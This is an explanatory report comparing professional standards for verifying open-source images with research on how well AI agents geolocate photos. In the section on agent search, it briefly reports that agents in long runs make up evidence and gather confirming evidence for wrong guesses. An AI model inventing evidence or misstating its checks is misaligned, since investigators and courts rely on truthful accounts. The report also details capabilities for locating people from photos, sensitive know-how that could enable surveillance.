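# Can language model agents meet professional standards for verifying open-source evidence?

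## What investigators must show when they verify an image

Open-source investigation uses publicly available material, such as social media photos and videos, satellite images, flight logs and government data, to establish facts. Journalists, human rights researchers, UN commissions of inquiry and war crimes prosecutors use it, often because they cannot enter the place they are studying. A common task begins with a video of a killing, posted by an unknown account with a caption giving a town and a date, either or both of which may be wrong. The investigator tries to find out where and when the video was filmed and how it got onto the internet, and must then document the work so that an editor, a defence lawyer or a judge can check it.

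Geolocation means establishing where someone took an image, and chronolocation means establishing when. Provenance is the origin of an item (who made it, when and where) and its path to the investigator. Once the investigator has a copy, the chain of custody records who or what held the item, when, and what they did to it. That record should include a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so an investigator who recorded it on the day of the download can show two years later that the file is still the same, but not that it was genuine when downloaded.

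Software now attempts some of this work. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text, and usually images, to produce text in reply to a request. A language model agent is a language model that works in steps and can use tools such as web search, maps, image search or code. A user can give an agent a photo and get back a pair of coordinates, but finding coordinates is a smaller part of what the profession demands of an investigator than an outsider might expect.

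### The Berkeley Protocol

Journalists, who answered to editors and readers, led the development of many of these methods. Mehandru and Koenig's *ICTs, Social Media, & the Future of Human Rights* describes how courts' stricter requirements for verification and chain of custody created a need for standards that lawyers were only beginning to set out.

The main attempt to set professional standards for open-source investigation is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), published by the UN's human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley. The two institutions held more than 150 consultations with experts and drew on a working group from the prosecutor's office of the International Criminal Court. According to the foreword, they wrote it because courts and fact-finding bodies had been using online material "in a largely ad hoc manner". They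 modelled the project on two older UN protocols, one for investigating suspicious deaths and one for documenting torture. They wrote about principles rather than specific software because they expected tools to change and the principles to last. They acknowledge that the resulting requirements may be stricter than journalists and campaigners are used to.

Five of the principles are professional: accountability, competency, objectivity, legality and security awareness. Accountability matters most here. Investigators should document each step, from finding an item to reporting on it, and should expect that someone may question their method, possibly when they testify in court. They may automate parts of the work, but they have to understand the software they use, and either they or its developers have to be able to explain it in court. That requirement is difficult for anyone working with a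 language model. Competency means having proper training and admitting gaps in the data. For objectivity, OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley ask investigators to consider several working hypotheses at once and to search with more than one engine and browser, because results vary with the user's location, device and search history. Legality mainly concerns privacy and data protection law. Security awareness means not leaving a trail that the subjects of the investigation could follow.

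The four methodological principles are accuracy, data minimization, preservation and security by design. Accuracy includes acknowledging weak points and not overstating conclusions, and the two institutions suggest peer review to help with both. Data minimization and preservation are in tension. Investigators should collect only what the investigation needs, because keeping unneeded personal data puts the people in it at risk, but a platform may delete a crucial video before anyone saves it. Security by design means building the team's systems to be safe by default. A separate group of ethical principles covers dignity, humility, inclusivity, independence and transparency. Humility, for example, includes correcting one's errors.

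### Six stages of an investigation

OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley divide an investigation into six stages and draw them as a cycle, because investigators tend to return to searching when they find something new.

Investigators start with online inquiry, which covers searching for new material and monitoring known accounts. They write down the question, the established facts, their assumptions, their search terms and how they found each relevant item. They do not have to record every search result.

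Investigators then make a preliminary assessment before downloading anything. They consider whether the item is relevant, whether it looks reliable on its face, whether the platform will take it down, whether the file is safe to open, and what duties come with holding it. Removal is a serious worry with footage of atrocities, because graphic videos can be strong evidence of a crime and are among the most likely to disappear.

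For court use, investigators must collect at least the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the full page. Good practice is to also collect the media file itself, its metadata (data about the file, such as its creation date) and the surrounding comments, and to record the collector's name, the collecting machine's address, the time and a hash. To preserve the evidence, investigators keep an untouched original separate from the working copies and document every change. Computer specialists recommend keeping at least three copies on two kinds of storage, with one copy in a different place.

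Verification is the fifth stage, so the investigator should already have a preserved file and a log of the search that led to it. In the last stage, investigative analysis, the team interprets what it has verified, for instance by mapping incidents or comparing vehicles across videos, and looks for gaps that need more work. The written report should describe the method in enough detail for others to replicate it, and state any gaps or uncertainties that could affect the findings. An annex covers how to validate new tools. Admissibility depends on each court's own rules.

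Bellingcat, which publishes open-source investigations, and the Global Legal Action Network, an organisation of lawyers, turned these principles into a routine in their *Methodology for Online Open Source Investigations into Incidents Taking Place in Ukraine* (2022). Each investigator works on a dedicated, encrypted computer. A browser plug-in called Hunchly saves every page the investigator visits, a separate document holds the search terms and a running log, and each incident has its own folder with a fixed structure. Nobody may edit the Hunchly record alone. Anyone who needs to remove something, such as a stray personal detail, consults the lead researcher, who can note the change. Investigators must look for information that points away from a violation as well as towards one, because a future defendant may need it. They record every step to keep the work "replicable and traceable". The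 two organisations tested the evidential side of the method in 2021 at a mock hearing modelled on an English court, and revised the draft afterwards. They acknowledge that investigators need time to work "quite slowly", and that the method may not suit an organisation that has to get through a lot of data fast.

### Source, file and content

Verification has three parts in the Protocol: source analysis, technical analysis and content analysis. Investigators should compare the results for consistency. McDermott Rees and Koenig, two law professors who helped write a guide to such imagery for judges, explain the three parts in *Counsel*, a magazine for barristers. They include cases in which one of these analyses would have revealed the problem.

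In source analysis, an investigator tries to trace an item to whoever made or first posted it, and to judge how far to trust them. In 2014 major news organisations reported as true a video of a small Syrian boy rescuing a girl under fire, which a professional crew had filmed in Malta. McDermott Rees and Koenig write that if the newsrooms had looked at the account that first posted the video, they would have seen that it had never posted anything similar, which was odd in a war where the people filming tended to post constantly. An investigator can rarely be sure of having found the original source, because a video may have passed through emails or private chat groups before anyone made it public. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley therefore recommend the wording "first copy found online". Failing to identify the author usually doesn't prevent verification, since there are other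 ways to authenticate an item.

In technical analysis, investigators read the file's metadata and look for signs of alteration. Social media platforms routinely strip metadata, and what survives can mislead. One video file held two creation dates, and researchers concluded that one was the day of filming and the other the day someone saved the file to a computer. McDermott Rees and Koenig say the question they hear most often in training sessions is whether a program can tell real from fake, and they advise against relying on such a program. Detection tools typically do worse on grainy footage and on languages other than English, and conflict footage often has both features.

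Content analysis is the study of what the image shows. It includes geolocation and chronolocation, as well as simpler checks of whether the item contradicts itself, has been cut short, or agrees with outside information such as weather records. McDermott Rees and Koenig say the most common deception they have seen is posting a real image from an earlier event as if it were new. Alleged pictures of the war in Gaza, for example, have included footage from Syria, Yemen, Egypt and Sweden. Content analysis is the part of verification most likely to expose this. A reverse image search, which takes an image and returns pages with the same or similar ones, can reveal an earlier appearance.

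A team can do well at verifying a video's place and date but badly at verifying its source. In *How a Werfalli Execution Site Was Geolocated* (2017), Bellingcat located a video of twenty executions in Libya, one of the videos behind an International Criminal Court arrest warrant. The researchers matched sand tracks, vegetation, a fence and unfinished buildings to a spot on the western side of Benghazi. They used satellite images to date the video. Images from 17 July 2017 showed about fifteen dark spots, very likely blood, where the bodies lay in the video, and images from 11 and 14 July showed none. But the article originally suggested that the Facebook user who uploaded the video might have filmed it. Bellingcat removed the suggestion after he told the group he had only reshared the video from an earlier source.

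### One location, step by step

In early March 2021, five videos appeared online that showed soldiers detaining and then killing a group of unarmed men, apparently in Ethiopia's Tigray region. The outlet that first published them had ties to one side in the war there, and the Ethiopian military called the videos a fabrication. Amnesty International's *How to Crack Complex Geolocation Challenges* (2021) describes in detail how its researchers, working with CNN, found the place. Four of the clips had the same setting, which the researchers located in the following steps.

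The first clue was that the soldiers and their prisoners stood at the edge of an escarpment, a long steep drop. Rumours about the location were circulating, and the team eventually narrowed the search to an area south-east of Mahibere Dego, a small town with many escarpments nearby.

The researchers next used shadows to narrow down the location. The shadows in the videos were longer than the people were tall, so the sun was low, and since the later shootings took place at dusk, it had to be evening, not morning. The researchers worked out that the shadows ran roughly between south-west and north-east, which let them exclude many parts of the plateau. They then checked every escarpment near the town that had the right general features and settled on one likely spot, at 13.999696, 38.788995.

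The researchers were convinced of the general location but still had doubts. A gully in the footage resembled one in Google Earth Pro, a program that drapes satellite images over a model of the terrain, but the profile of the mountains in the background did not quite match. Either the exact spot or the terrain model could have been wrong. The model was crude. The researchers found that for this part of Ethiopia it missed any detail smaller than roughly 65 to 85 metres, and they took its height error to be as much as 5.6 metres, a published figure for Africa.

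To find out which it was, they exported the terrain into 3D modelling software, laid a sharper commercial satellite image over it, and reconstructed the phone's position and movement from the footage. They set the camera's position using the frame that showed the gully most clearly, then matched a curved path on the mountainside, a dense patch of greenery on a hilltop and the outline of the mountain behind. They also placed model bushes where small dark patches in the satellite image looked like bushes, and these lined up with the bushes in the video. The outline of the gully never fitted exactly, but when the team rebuilt the foreground, it estimated that the real ground differed from Google's version by about two metres, well inside the known error. The fifth video, from a second site with fewer distinctive features, had a wider margin of error, and Amnesty International wrote that an investigation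 has to communicate such lower confidence clearly.

BBC Africa Eye, Bellingcat and Newsy had investigated the same footage separately, which provided a check on Amnesty's estimate. They used a different program for the mountain outlines, and their estimate was about 250 metres away. In Amnesty's model, the slope at that point was too steep for the scene. But its researchers could not rule the point out, because the satellite image suggested a cliff and the elevation data might have been less accurate there than elsewhere. They concluded that the difference did not matter, because both investigations needed only the general location. This seems right for a claim that soldiers killed prisoners near Mahibere Dego. If the claim had been that a particular army post overlooked the killings, 250 metres might have determined whether it was true.

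The check was also limited, as Amnesty points out, because the other team's program had the same kinds of flaw in its terrain. Two groups that rely on similar data can make the same error. Amnesty also could not identify the killers from the landscape alone, so it would not publish without testimony from eyewitnesses or the victims' families.

Most investigations have no rival team working on the same footage, and organisations arrange their own reviews. Under Bellingcat's *Editorial Standards & Practices*, fellow researchers review a story before it goes to editing. The Centre for Information Resilience says a senior investigator reviews each item after the analyst has finished. CheckFirst's *Our review process for OSINT operations* (OSINT means open-source intelligence) describes the most formal arrangement. Internal and external reviewers score the investigation and sign the assessment,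 and CheckFirst publishes only if the score is above 80%.

### Leads and verifications

If someone had looked at the Tigray videos in the first week of March and named the right hillside without showing how they knew, Amnesty would have had a very good lead but not a verification. It could have offered the Ethiopian military no evidence for the location beyond that person's opinion.

In the legal literature, Mehandru and Koenig explain, a lead is information that points investigators towards potential evidence, and it doesn't yet have to be reliable. Under its editorial standards, Bellingcat treats anything from an anonymous source as only a lead until its staff can confirm it by methods that would let other researchers reach the same result independently. The rule applies even when the tip is specific. PetaPixel's *A Russian Missile Crew Was Geolocated From Just This Photo* (2022) concerns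 a group portrait that someone sent to Bellingcat from a throwaway email account, with the name of the defence ministry site where it was supposedly taken. The investigators still had to prove the location against satellite imagery. In Bellingcat's *Stunt Geolocation* (2015), a Twitter user offered a photo of a Russian military vehicle with coordinates to six decimal places. Six decimals of latitude correspond to about ten centimetres on the ground, but investigators can't rely on even such precise coordinates until someone has compared the photo with the place.

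Investigators check official sources in the same way, because official claims can be wrong. First Draft's *Ukraine and MH17* describes a geolocation that took nineteen months. Ukraine's defence ministry had told a Dutch reporter that the footage came from near an airfield in Kramatorsk. Bellingcat and others searched but found no match within ten kilometres of the site.

A verification is a result that someone else can repeat. Eliot Higgins, who founded Bellingcat, said in an interview, *bellingcat open source material vastly under tapped by media*, that "Anyone can go and double check our working," and that those who object can follow the same process to show where it went wrong. Three Bellingcat researchers make a similar case in *Seven Deadly Sins of Bad Open Source Research*, republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network. They say researchers should link to the original post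 where that does no harm, archive it, show their working and admit what the material cannot establish. They expect mistakes, but object to researchers asking people to take their word.

A well-documented geolocation can be repeatable and still be wrong, and a hunch can be right. Documentation is useful because it lets a sceptical reader find a mistaken match, whereas a hunch gives them nothing to examine. An agent that names the right street for nine photos out of ten is therefore an excellent source of leads, but an investigator who cannot tell which answer is wrong still has to verify all ten.

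### Five requirements

The five requirements below condense the Berkeley Protocol and the working rules of the organisations above. This report judges agents against them, though no official body has issued them as a list.

1. Precision sufficient for the claim. For Amnesty's purposes the general area was enough. A claim about which building a shot came from needs the building. Dates work the same way: satellite images placed the Libyan executions within a few days, which was enough to test the date that the commander gave on camera.

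2. Visible, repeatable reasoning. A reader should be able to see which feature in the image matches which feature on the map, open the same imagery and go through the same steps. That includes the places the investigator excluded, and why.

3. Preserved material with a record of handling. The investigator keeps the original file, its web address, a capture of the page and a hash, with a log of who held the file and what they did to it. Without these, a deleted post can leave even a correct finding with nothing behind it.

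4. Independent checking. Someone who did not do the work goes through it before publication. The check is stronger if the checker also uses different data, as the two teams in Tigray could do only in part.

5. Truthful statement of uncertainty. The investigator gives the margin of error, mentions the features that did not match, and lowers the stated confidence where the evidence is thinner. The account of the work has to be true as well: anyone who reports having compared a photo with satellite imagery must actually have done so.

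## Benchmarks of photo geolocation, with and without search tools

Geolocation is the part of verification that researchers can score most easily. A benchmark is a fixed set of photos with known coordinates and a fixed scoring method. Researchers hide the coordinates, ask a model where each photo was taken, and measure how far its guess is from the true location. They usually report the median distance error, which is the distance that half the guesses fall within, and the share of guesses within a given radius. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) uses the field's standard radii: 1 km for the street, 25 km for the city, 200 km for the region, 750 km for the country and 2,500 km for the continent.

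In the Tigray case, Amnesty's researchers and another team differed by about 250 metres. A guess can be off by four times that distance and still count as correct at the strictest of these radii.

### Anthropic's test of 6,000 photos

Some of the best results to date come from Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026), which tested how well models could work out where a person was from a photo. The test used photos with precise location tags and permissive licences from YFCC100M, a public collection of Flickr pictures. Anthropic removed pictures that nobody could place, such as vector art and extreme close-ups, and sampled the rest by continent. The models saw each photo without its metadata and had no reverse image search or other tools, so they could rely only on what they had learned in training.

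| Model or group of players | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr players, Champion Division | 151 km | not reported |
| GeoGuessr players, Master Division | 174 km | not reported |
| GeoGuessr players, Gold Division | 1,714 km | not reported |

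The first four models are Anthropic's own, and Kimi K3 is a Chinese model with downloadable weights. The players' results come from a different test that used different pictures.

Mythos Preview's median error of about 37 km is roughly a quarter of the Champion Division's 151 km, yet the model missed by more than 1 km on roughly three photos in four. Both are possible because the median depends only on the middle guess. Of the 6,000 photos, Mythos Preview placed about 1,420 within 1 km and another 1,580 or so between 1 and 37 km away. The remaining 3,000 guesses were more than 37 km off, and the median would be the same if all of them were on the wrong continent. A model can beat the players' median by identifying the right part of the country more often than they do, without finding the street.

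Models can also differ much more on one of the two measures than on the other. Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have nearly the same median, but Kimi K3 placed about 1.7 times as many photos within 1 km. Mythos Preview's median was four fifths lower than Opus 5's, but its share within 1 km was less than six percentage points higher. PIGEON, an older system that Haas and colleagues trained specially for the task, shows the same pattern more starkly. It outperformed Champion Division players in 2023 and won all six games against a leading professional, but on a separate set of 5,000 Street View locations it placed 5.4% of its guesses within 1 km.

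Anthropic attributes the Mythos models' jump over Opus to better vision and world knowledge. In its example, a photo of a pub called the Stags Head, Mythos 5 used other clues to place the pub correctly in Cape Town. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both focused on a better-known pub of that name in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, and Opus 5, after some confusion, answered Melbourne.

### The comparison with GeoGuessr players

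Anthropic took its human figures from Haas and colleagues instead of asking people to locate the same photos. Haas and colleagues had entered PIGEON anonymously in 458 matches of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a Street View scene and guess its location on a map. The Champion Division is the top 0.01% of players. Anthropic concludes from this comparison that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities" on outdoor photos. Bellingcat replied to this claim.

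Anthropic acknowledges some of the problems with the comparison. The players could turn and move around in Street View scenes, whereas the models had a single photo from someone's camera. That should favour the players, probably by a lot. When Haas and colleagues gave a version of their model four views of a place instead of one, its median error fell from 131.1 to 60.8 km.

Other differences favour the models. GeoGuessr makes the rounds harder as a match goes on, and Haas and colleagues say this is why PIGEON did worse in live matches than on their ordinary test locations. The players were also racing an opponent, whose guess could leave them as little as 15 seconds to make their own. Street View scenes can show any stretch of road, while Flickr photos tend to show something the photographer thought worth photographing. There is no obvious way to weigh all these differences against each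 other, so the table can't show whether Mythos Preview would do better than a top player on the same pictures, or by how much.

*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) made a more direct comparison by testing 23 models on 42 rounds from the GeoGuessr World Cup finals. The models could turn, zoom and move in an offline copy of Street View. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 out of 5,000 points per round, while the players averaged 4,770. Those averages correspond to errors of about 207 km and 70 km.

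The humans and models again worked under different conditions. The human score takes the better of two finalists' guesses in each round, which raises it. The players had one minute and a map to click on, while the models had up to 40 steps and had to give coordinates from memory. Mao and colleagues did not test the Mythos models, so their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

Even a fair win over GeoGuessr champions would be at a different task from that of investigators, who can take weeks over a photo and have to show why the place matches.

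### How an agent searches for a location

An agent with search tools works more like an investigator than a model that guesses from one look does. Three systems from 2026 follow much the same steps, though their details differ. *LocationAgent* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) coordinates several tools around an existing commercial model. *REVERSE* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to search and to judge what it finds. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes GeoPAVE, which proposes candidate places and then tests them.

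The agent starts by inspecting the image for clues such as signs, road markings, buildings and plants. It can zoom in on part of the picture or run a program that reads text. Some clues narrow the location much more than others of the same type. Li, Xiao and colleagues point out that a McDonald's sign indicates little more than a commercial area, whereas a sign for the chain Bainian Yili narrows the search to Beijing and its surroundings.

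Next, GeoPAVE lists up to three hypotheses about the location, each with coordinates, a confidence score, a reason, and tags for anything still unclear, such as unreadable text or conflicting clues. The Berkeley Protocol likewise asks human investigators to keep several hypotheses open.

The agent then searches for evidence. In GeoPAVE, fixed rules match each tag to a tool: a text reader, a web search, or map data on nearby businesses, terrain and water. The REVERSE agent can run a reverse image search on a cropped part of the photo, because a search on the whole photo may return matches for something large that doesn't help identify the location.

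The agent then compares what it found with the photo. GeoPAVE labels each piece of evidence as supporting, refuting or refining a candidate and adjusts that candidate's score. A severe contradiction rules the candidate out. The REVERSE agent must list the search results it considers useful, and may list none.

Finally, the agent revises its answer or goes back to searching. LocationAgent has a separate component that records what the agent has tried and found, because agents in long runs tend to lose track, repeat searches and make up evidence.

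One of GeoPAVE's successes involved all of these steps. The photo showed a wholesale market with lorries. The system listed the "Central de Abasto" markets in Mexico City and Guadalajara as candidates and ranked Mexico City first. Map data showed that the surroundings of the Mexico City candidate didn't fit the scene, while the Guadalajara candidate had market businesses nearby. The system switched to Guadalajara, which was correct.

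### What the tools add

Researchers use ablation to find out what each part of a system contributes: they remove one part at a time and run the test again. The table compares each system with the same underlying model without search tools.

| System and test photos | Measure | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocationAgent, 300 photos from China | Within 1 km | 2.0% | 54.3% |
| REVERSE, 2,997 Flickr photos | Within 1 km | 18.1% | 22.5% |
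| GeoPAVE, 2,524 street photos worldwide | Within 500 m | 14.9% | 16.9% |

LocationAgent's gain is much larger than the others, and most of it comes from searching with images. The share of photos it places within 1 km drops from 54.3% to 21.3% without image search, and to 36.3% without text search. Li, Xiao and colleagues suggest that image search keeps details that are lost when a model describes a picture in words.

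The choice of photos probably also matters. They came from a section of the game website Tuxun where people upload pictures for others to locate with search engines, and the researchers kept only those their annotators could solve. So every picture was already online and had enough clues for a person to locate it. An image search could return the same building from another angle or the photo itself with its caption, and the benchmark results don't distinguish between these cases.

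Li, Xiao and colleagues also report three figures for LocationAgent that can't all be correct: the city it named always matched the city its coordinates fell in, the named city was right 84.7% of the time, and the coordinates' city was right 100% of the time. The tools clearly helped on this set, but 54.3% is a poor guide to how they would perform on other photos.

REVERSE found a less clear benefit from search tools on a more ordinary collection of photos. Before any special training, the tools raised the share of photos that the small model placed within 25 km from 32.3% to 36.0%, but lowered the share within 750 km from 62.6% to 60.9%. The gain at 25 km may come from the model answering more often. With tools, it gave a usable answer for 83% of photos instead of 71%, and the scoring counts a missing answer as wrong. Among the photos it answered, the share within 25 km fell slightly, from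 about 45% to 43%. This comparison is rough because the two sets of answered photos differ, but it suggests that the tools did not make the model more accurate.

Li, Jia and colleagues then trained the model to choose regions, write queries and pick out useful results. The fairest comparison is with the same model trained on four million geotagged photos but given no tools. Relative to that baseline, search raised the share of photos located within 1 km by 4.4 percentage points and within 25 km by 5.8 points, but lowered the share within 750 km by 1.3 points. In a separate ablation, the share within 25 km fell from 45.4% to 43.6% when the researchers stopped rewarding the model for telling useful search results from useless ones.

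GeoPAVE's gain of two percentage points amounts to about 50 of 2,524 photos. A stronger model can make more difference than a search framework. On the Flickr set that REVERSE also used, GeoPAVE placed 15.9% of photos within 500 m, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its own placed 19.2%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the set's many indoor scenes, which favour large models with broad knowledge.

Mao and colleagues added web search to 13 models. On the championship rounds, seven models improved and six got worse, and on a second set of 80 locations only four improved. Kimi K2.5 nearly doubled its championship score, mainly because it stopped declining to answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash used up its steps searching and scored zero in all 42 rounds.

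*Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is often cited for a larger benefit. It found that an agent's mean error fell by up to 30.6% over five guesses, but the models date from 2024, so the figure is outdated. The improvement also came from letting the agent request more Street View images from the camera's true position, not from searching. An investigator could do this only after finding the location. When Jay and colleagues gave GPT-4o the results of a Google Lens search instead, its mean error rose by 85.3%, from 793 to 1,470 km. They suspected that irrelevant results had misled it. The newer systems handle search results much better, but irrelevant results remain their main difficulty.

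Search tools seem to help most when the photo contains something distinctive that is already on the web. On a second Flickr collection, with more everyday scenes and fewer landmarks, REVERSE placed 27.5% of photos within 25 km, compared with 35.9% for an older method that looks up similar geotagged pictures. Li, Jia and colleagues say image search tends to return generic results for such scenes. A photo of a residential street after an air strike would probably have more in common with these everyday scenes than with photos of landmarks.

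### Whether checking catches errors

The GeoPAVE ablation separates the effect of listing several candidate locations from the effect of checking them against outside evidence. The share of photos placed within 500 m was 14.9% for the plain model, 12.7% when the system listed candidates but didn't check them, and 16.9% when it did both. Within 750 km, the figures were 78.8%, 85.4% and 85.9%. Almost all the improvement at country scale therefore came from considering more than one place. At street scale, the improvement came from the checks, presumably because they moved a roughly correct guess to the right block.

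The checks also depended heavily on which tools were working. With text reading and map data but no web search, the system located 11.9% of photos to within 500 m, slightly fewer than with no checking.

Jiang and colleagues describe a case in which a system's recorded checks supported a wrong answer. A photo taken in Melbourne included the word "KICKZ", which the system connected with a shop of that name in Munich, making Munich a candidate. It then looked for evidence that fitted Munich and never tested whether the name existed anywhere else. Web searches that might have corrected the error failed to run. The system's final answer was 16,120 km from the true location.

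In another case, the photo showed a Moscow street at night, with almost no clues apart from a service provider's watermark. Moscow was never among the candidates. Nearby businesses on the map seemed to fit Sydney, and the system chose it. Checking listed candidates can't recover a place missing from the list unless the search happens to bring it up.

Both are single cases that the researchers picked as illustrations. Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *GeoAgent*, looked for the same weakness more systematically. They gave agents 1,200 Street View locations in 100 cities, allowed up to eight actions per location (turning, moving or guessing), and recorded how the guess changed after every action. The agents were poor at correcting a wrong first idea. Their average error stopped falling after about the fifth action and sometimes grew. Removing the limit didn't help, and Mukherjee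 and colleagues say it amplified confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. They tested mostly smaller and cheaper models, such as Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the strongest current models may do better.

An agent can also reject good evidence. Li, Jia and colleagues gave the trained and untrained versions of their model the same image search results for a photo of a sculpture in Zuccotti Park, New York. The results clearly pointed to the park, but the untrained model decided that the buildings looked more like Chicago, ran another search and settled on Chicago. The trained model accepted the first result, confirmed the coordinates with a text search and answered correctly.

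These results suggest that a checking step catches errors on balance, but only under fairly specific conditions. The right place has to be on the list or turn up in the search, and the evidence has to be of a kind that would look different if the first guess were wrong. A shop name that exists in several countries doesn't meet the second condition, however many pages about the Munich branch the agent finds. When these conditions aren't met, the same procedure gathers support for the first guess, and its log looks much like the log of a successful check. Someone could also plant evidence to mislead an agent, but nobody tried to do so in these tests.

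It is also unclear how often checking makes a correct answer wrong. Jiang and colleagues use correction recall as one of their measures, which counts wrong first guesses that the system corrected but not right ones that it changed for the worse. The gain from 12.7% to 16.9% is a net figure and could include a fair number of both.

### Test photos that models may have seen

Many benchmark photos have been public for a decade or more. If a model was trained on a test photo together with its caption or location tag, it can recall the location instead of inferring it from the image, and its score will overstate its accuracy on new photos.

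Haas and colleagues measured a milder form of the problem. In four of the five collections they used, between 58% and 77% of the test photos were taken within 100 metres of a photo in the standard training set. REVERSE was trained on a version of that set, and its main test collection is one of the four. The overlap may raise REVERSE's scores both with and without tools, but it doesn't affect the comparison between them, since both versions had the same training.

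Li, Xiao and colleagues also found signs of this. Other teams had reported that their small geolocation models placed 40% to 60% of photos within 25 km on public benchmarks. On the new Chinese photos, two of these models placed 13% and 21% within that distance. The researchers take this as evidence that the training data overlapped with the older tests. Limited training on Chinese locations could equally explain the drop, and probably both played a part.

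Recent tests of large models include better checks for memorised answers. Anthropic repeated its experiment with photos from after the models' training data ends, and reports a similar distribution of results. Mao and colleagues compared scores on the championship rounds, which anyone could have watched online, with scores on locations they had chosen themselves. The 23 models ranked in almost the same order on both sets, and 19 scored higher on the locations that had never been broadcast. Memorised answers therefore seem unlikely to explain the best models' high scores.

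Search tools can cause the same problem in another way, since an agent with reverse image search may find the test photo itself. Mao and colleagues prevented this by running their main test offline. Finding an earlier copy is useful in a real investigation, but an agent that scores well because captioned copies of its test photos are online will not do as well on a video first posted an hour ago.

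### Places with few photos

Models and agents depend on pictures that other people took and labelled, and those pictures cover the world unevenly. Mao and colleagues note that Street View has little or no imagery of mainland China and of much of Russia and Africa. Jiang and colleagues chose photos from places where people had checked in on the app Foursquare, and they warn that these photos probably over-represent busy commercial districts. Benchmarks that use such sources include few of the places where models are likely to be weakest, so their average scores may overstate how well a model would perform for an investigator working on, say, rural Ethiopia.

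Studies that have looked for regional differences have found them. Mukherjee and colleagues report a severe gap between cities in developed and developing countries across the models they tested. But some of that gap may come from how famous the cities are, since all five of the most visited cities in the sample are in developed countries, while 21 of the 35 least visited are in developing ones. Population density also matters within countries. In 2023, PIGEON's median error was under 10 km for the most densely populated fifth of its test locations, compared with 44 km overall.

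The results for China are the most detailed. GPT-5 placed 7.7% of the photos in the LocationAgent test within 1 km, and Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 8.7%. GPT-5.5 placed 19.2% of the worldwide Flickr photos within 500 m but only 7.7% of the photos in a benchmark of Chinese streets and businesses. Region can't fully explain the gap, because GPT-5.5 placed only 5.3% of GeoPAVE's own test photos, which come from around the world.

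A system with the right training data can close some of this gap. Thinking with Map, an agent that other researchers had trained on a large amount of Chinese material, placed 22.2% of the Chinese benchmark photos within 500 m when it ran four searches in parallel, more than any general model in the comparison. On the worldwide set it placed 9.1%. This suggests that similar training could help with places that are widely photographed but that Western models don't know well. It is less likely to help with places that few people have photographed, because there is little to train on and little for a search to find.

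### What a distance score leaves out

A distance score gives a lucky guess the same credit as a match that the agent could demonstrate. In the test by Mukherjee and colleagues, every location lay within two miles of the standard coordinates for its city. A model that recognised the city and gave those coordinates would always have been within about 3 km, without identifying anything about the street. Gemini 3.0 Flash's median error of 5 km is therefore not evidence of neighbourhood-level precision.

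Models score lower when tested on smaller details. Mao and colleagues asked models to name the country, state, city or street of a scene they could walk around in. The five best models named the right country in 81% to 89% of cases, but the right street in only three to five of eleven cases. Another task was to find, read or count things near the starting point, such as reading a sign around the corner. No model got more than 35% of those questions right. The task is artificial, but investigators do something similar when they match a fence, a gully or a row of buildings between a video and a satellite image.

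The scoring can also penalize an agent for declining to answer. In the tests by Mao and colleagues, an answer of "I do not know" scored zero, while any guess scored something. Two of the lowest-ranked models, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, answered only about 23 and 28 of the 80 locations that the researchers had chosen themselves. On those, they averaged 4,324 and 4,419 points, slightly more than GPT-5.4, which answered all 80 and ranked third. Mao and colleagues caution that each model answered a different selection, and the two may have skipped the hard ones. Skipping hard locations would still help an investigator, though, by showing which answers deserve attention first.

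The headline scores also don't account for an agent's margin of error or whether the parts of its answer agree with each other. Li, Xiao and colleagues did compare the city each model named with the city its coordinates fell in. The two disagreed in 6% of cases for GPT-5 and 11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

LocationAgent also has the strictest rule about evidence. Its instructions require it to base every answer on something it has retrieved. With text search as its only search tool, it named the right city for 49.7% of the photos. The same model got 58.0% when it could guess freely, but an editor could at least look up the evidence behind LocationAgent's answers.

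## Tests by investigators and fact-checkers on unpublished photos

Investigators and fact-checkers have been testing AI geolocation since 2023, mostly on pictures from their own phones. Bellingcat has published four rounds of tests. *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* ("Has AI surpassed humans at geolocation?", 2026) describes a fifth test, by the fact-checking desk of the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper).

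These tests used far fewer photos than Anthropic's 6,000, but professional image verifiers chose the photos and judged the answers. In the later rounds, they deliberately used photos that had never been online.

### Why the photos have to be new

A model doesn't have to work out where a public photo was taken if it saw the photo in training or can find a copy online. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* that researchers rarely test language models on images that appear in no public dataset.

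According to The Paper, the commercial geolocation service GeoSeer advertises that it places 67% of the photos in IM2GPS3k, a public test set from Flickr, within 1 km. The search agent REVERSE placed 22.5% of similar Flickr photos within that distance. GeoSeer may be better, but a tool with image search could also find many of the test photos on Flickr with their locations attached. On The Paper's ten new photos, GeoSeer placed far fewer within 1 km than within 25 km.

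A photo straight from someone's phone removes both shortcuts. Phones usually write the coordinates into the file, so the tester notes these as the correct answer, deletes them from a copy and uploads the copy.

Publishing a test photo makes it unsuitable for later tests. Bellingcat illustrated its June 2025 article with five of its 25 test photos and had to drop those five when it repeated the test in August, according to its *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. The August article published another test photo. Keeping the photos private avoids this problem, but then readers can't judge how hard the photos were or repeat the test. Even a private photo reaches an AI company's servers when someone uploads it to a chatbot.

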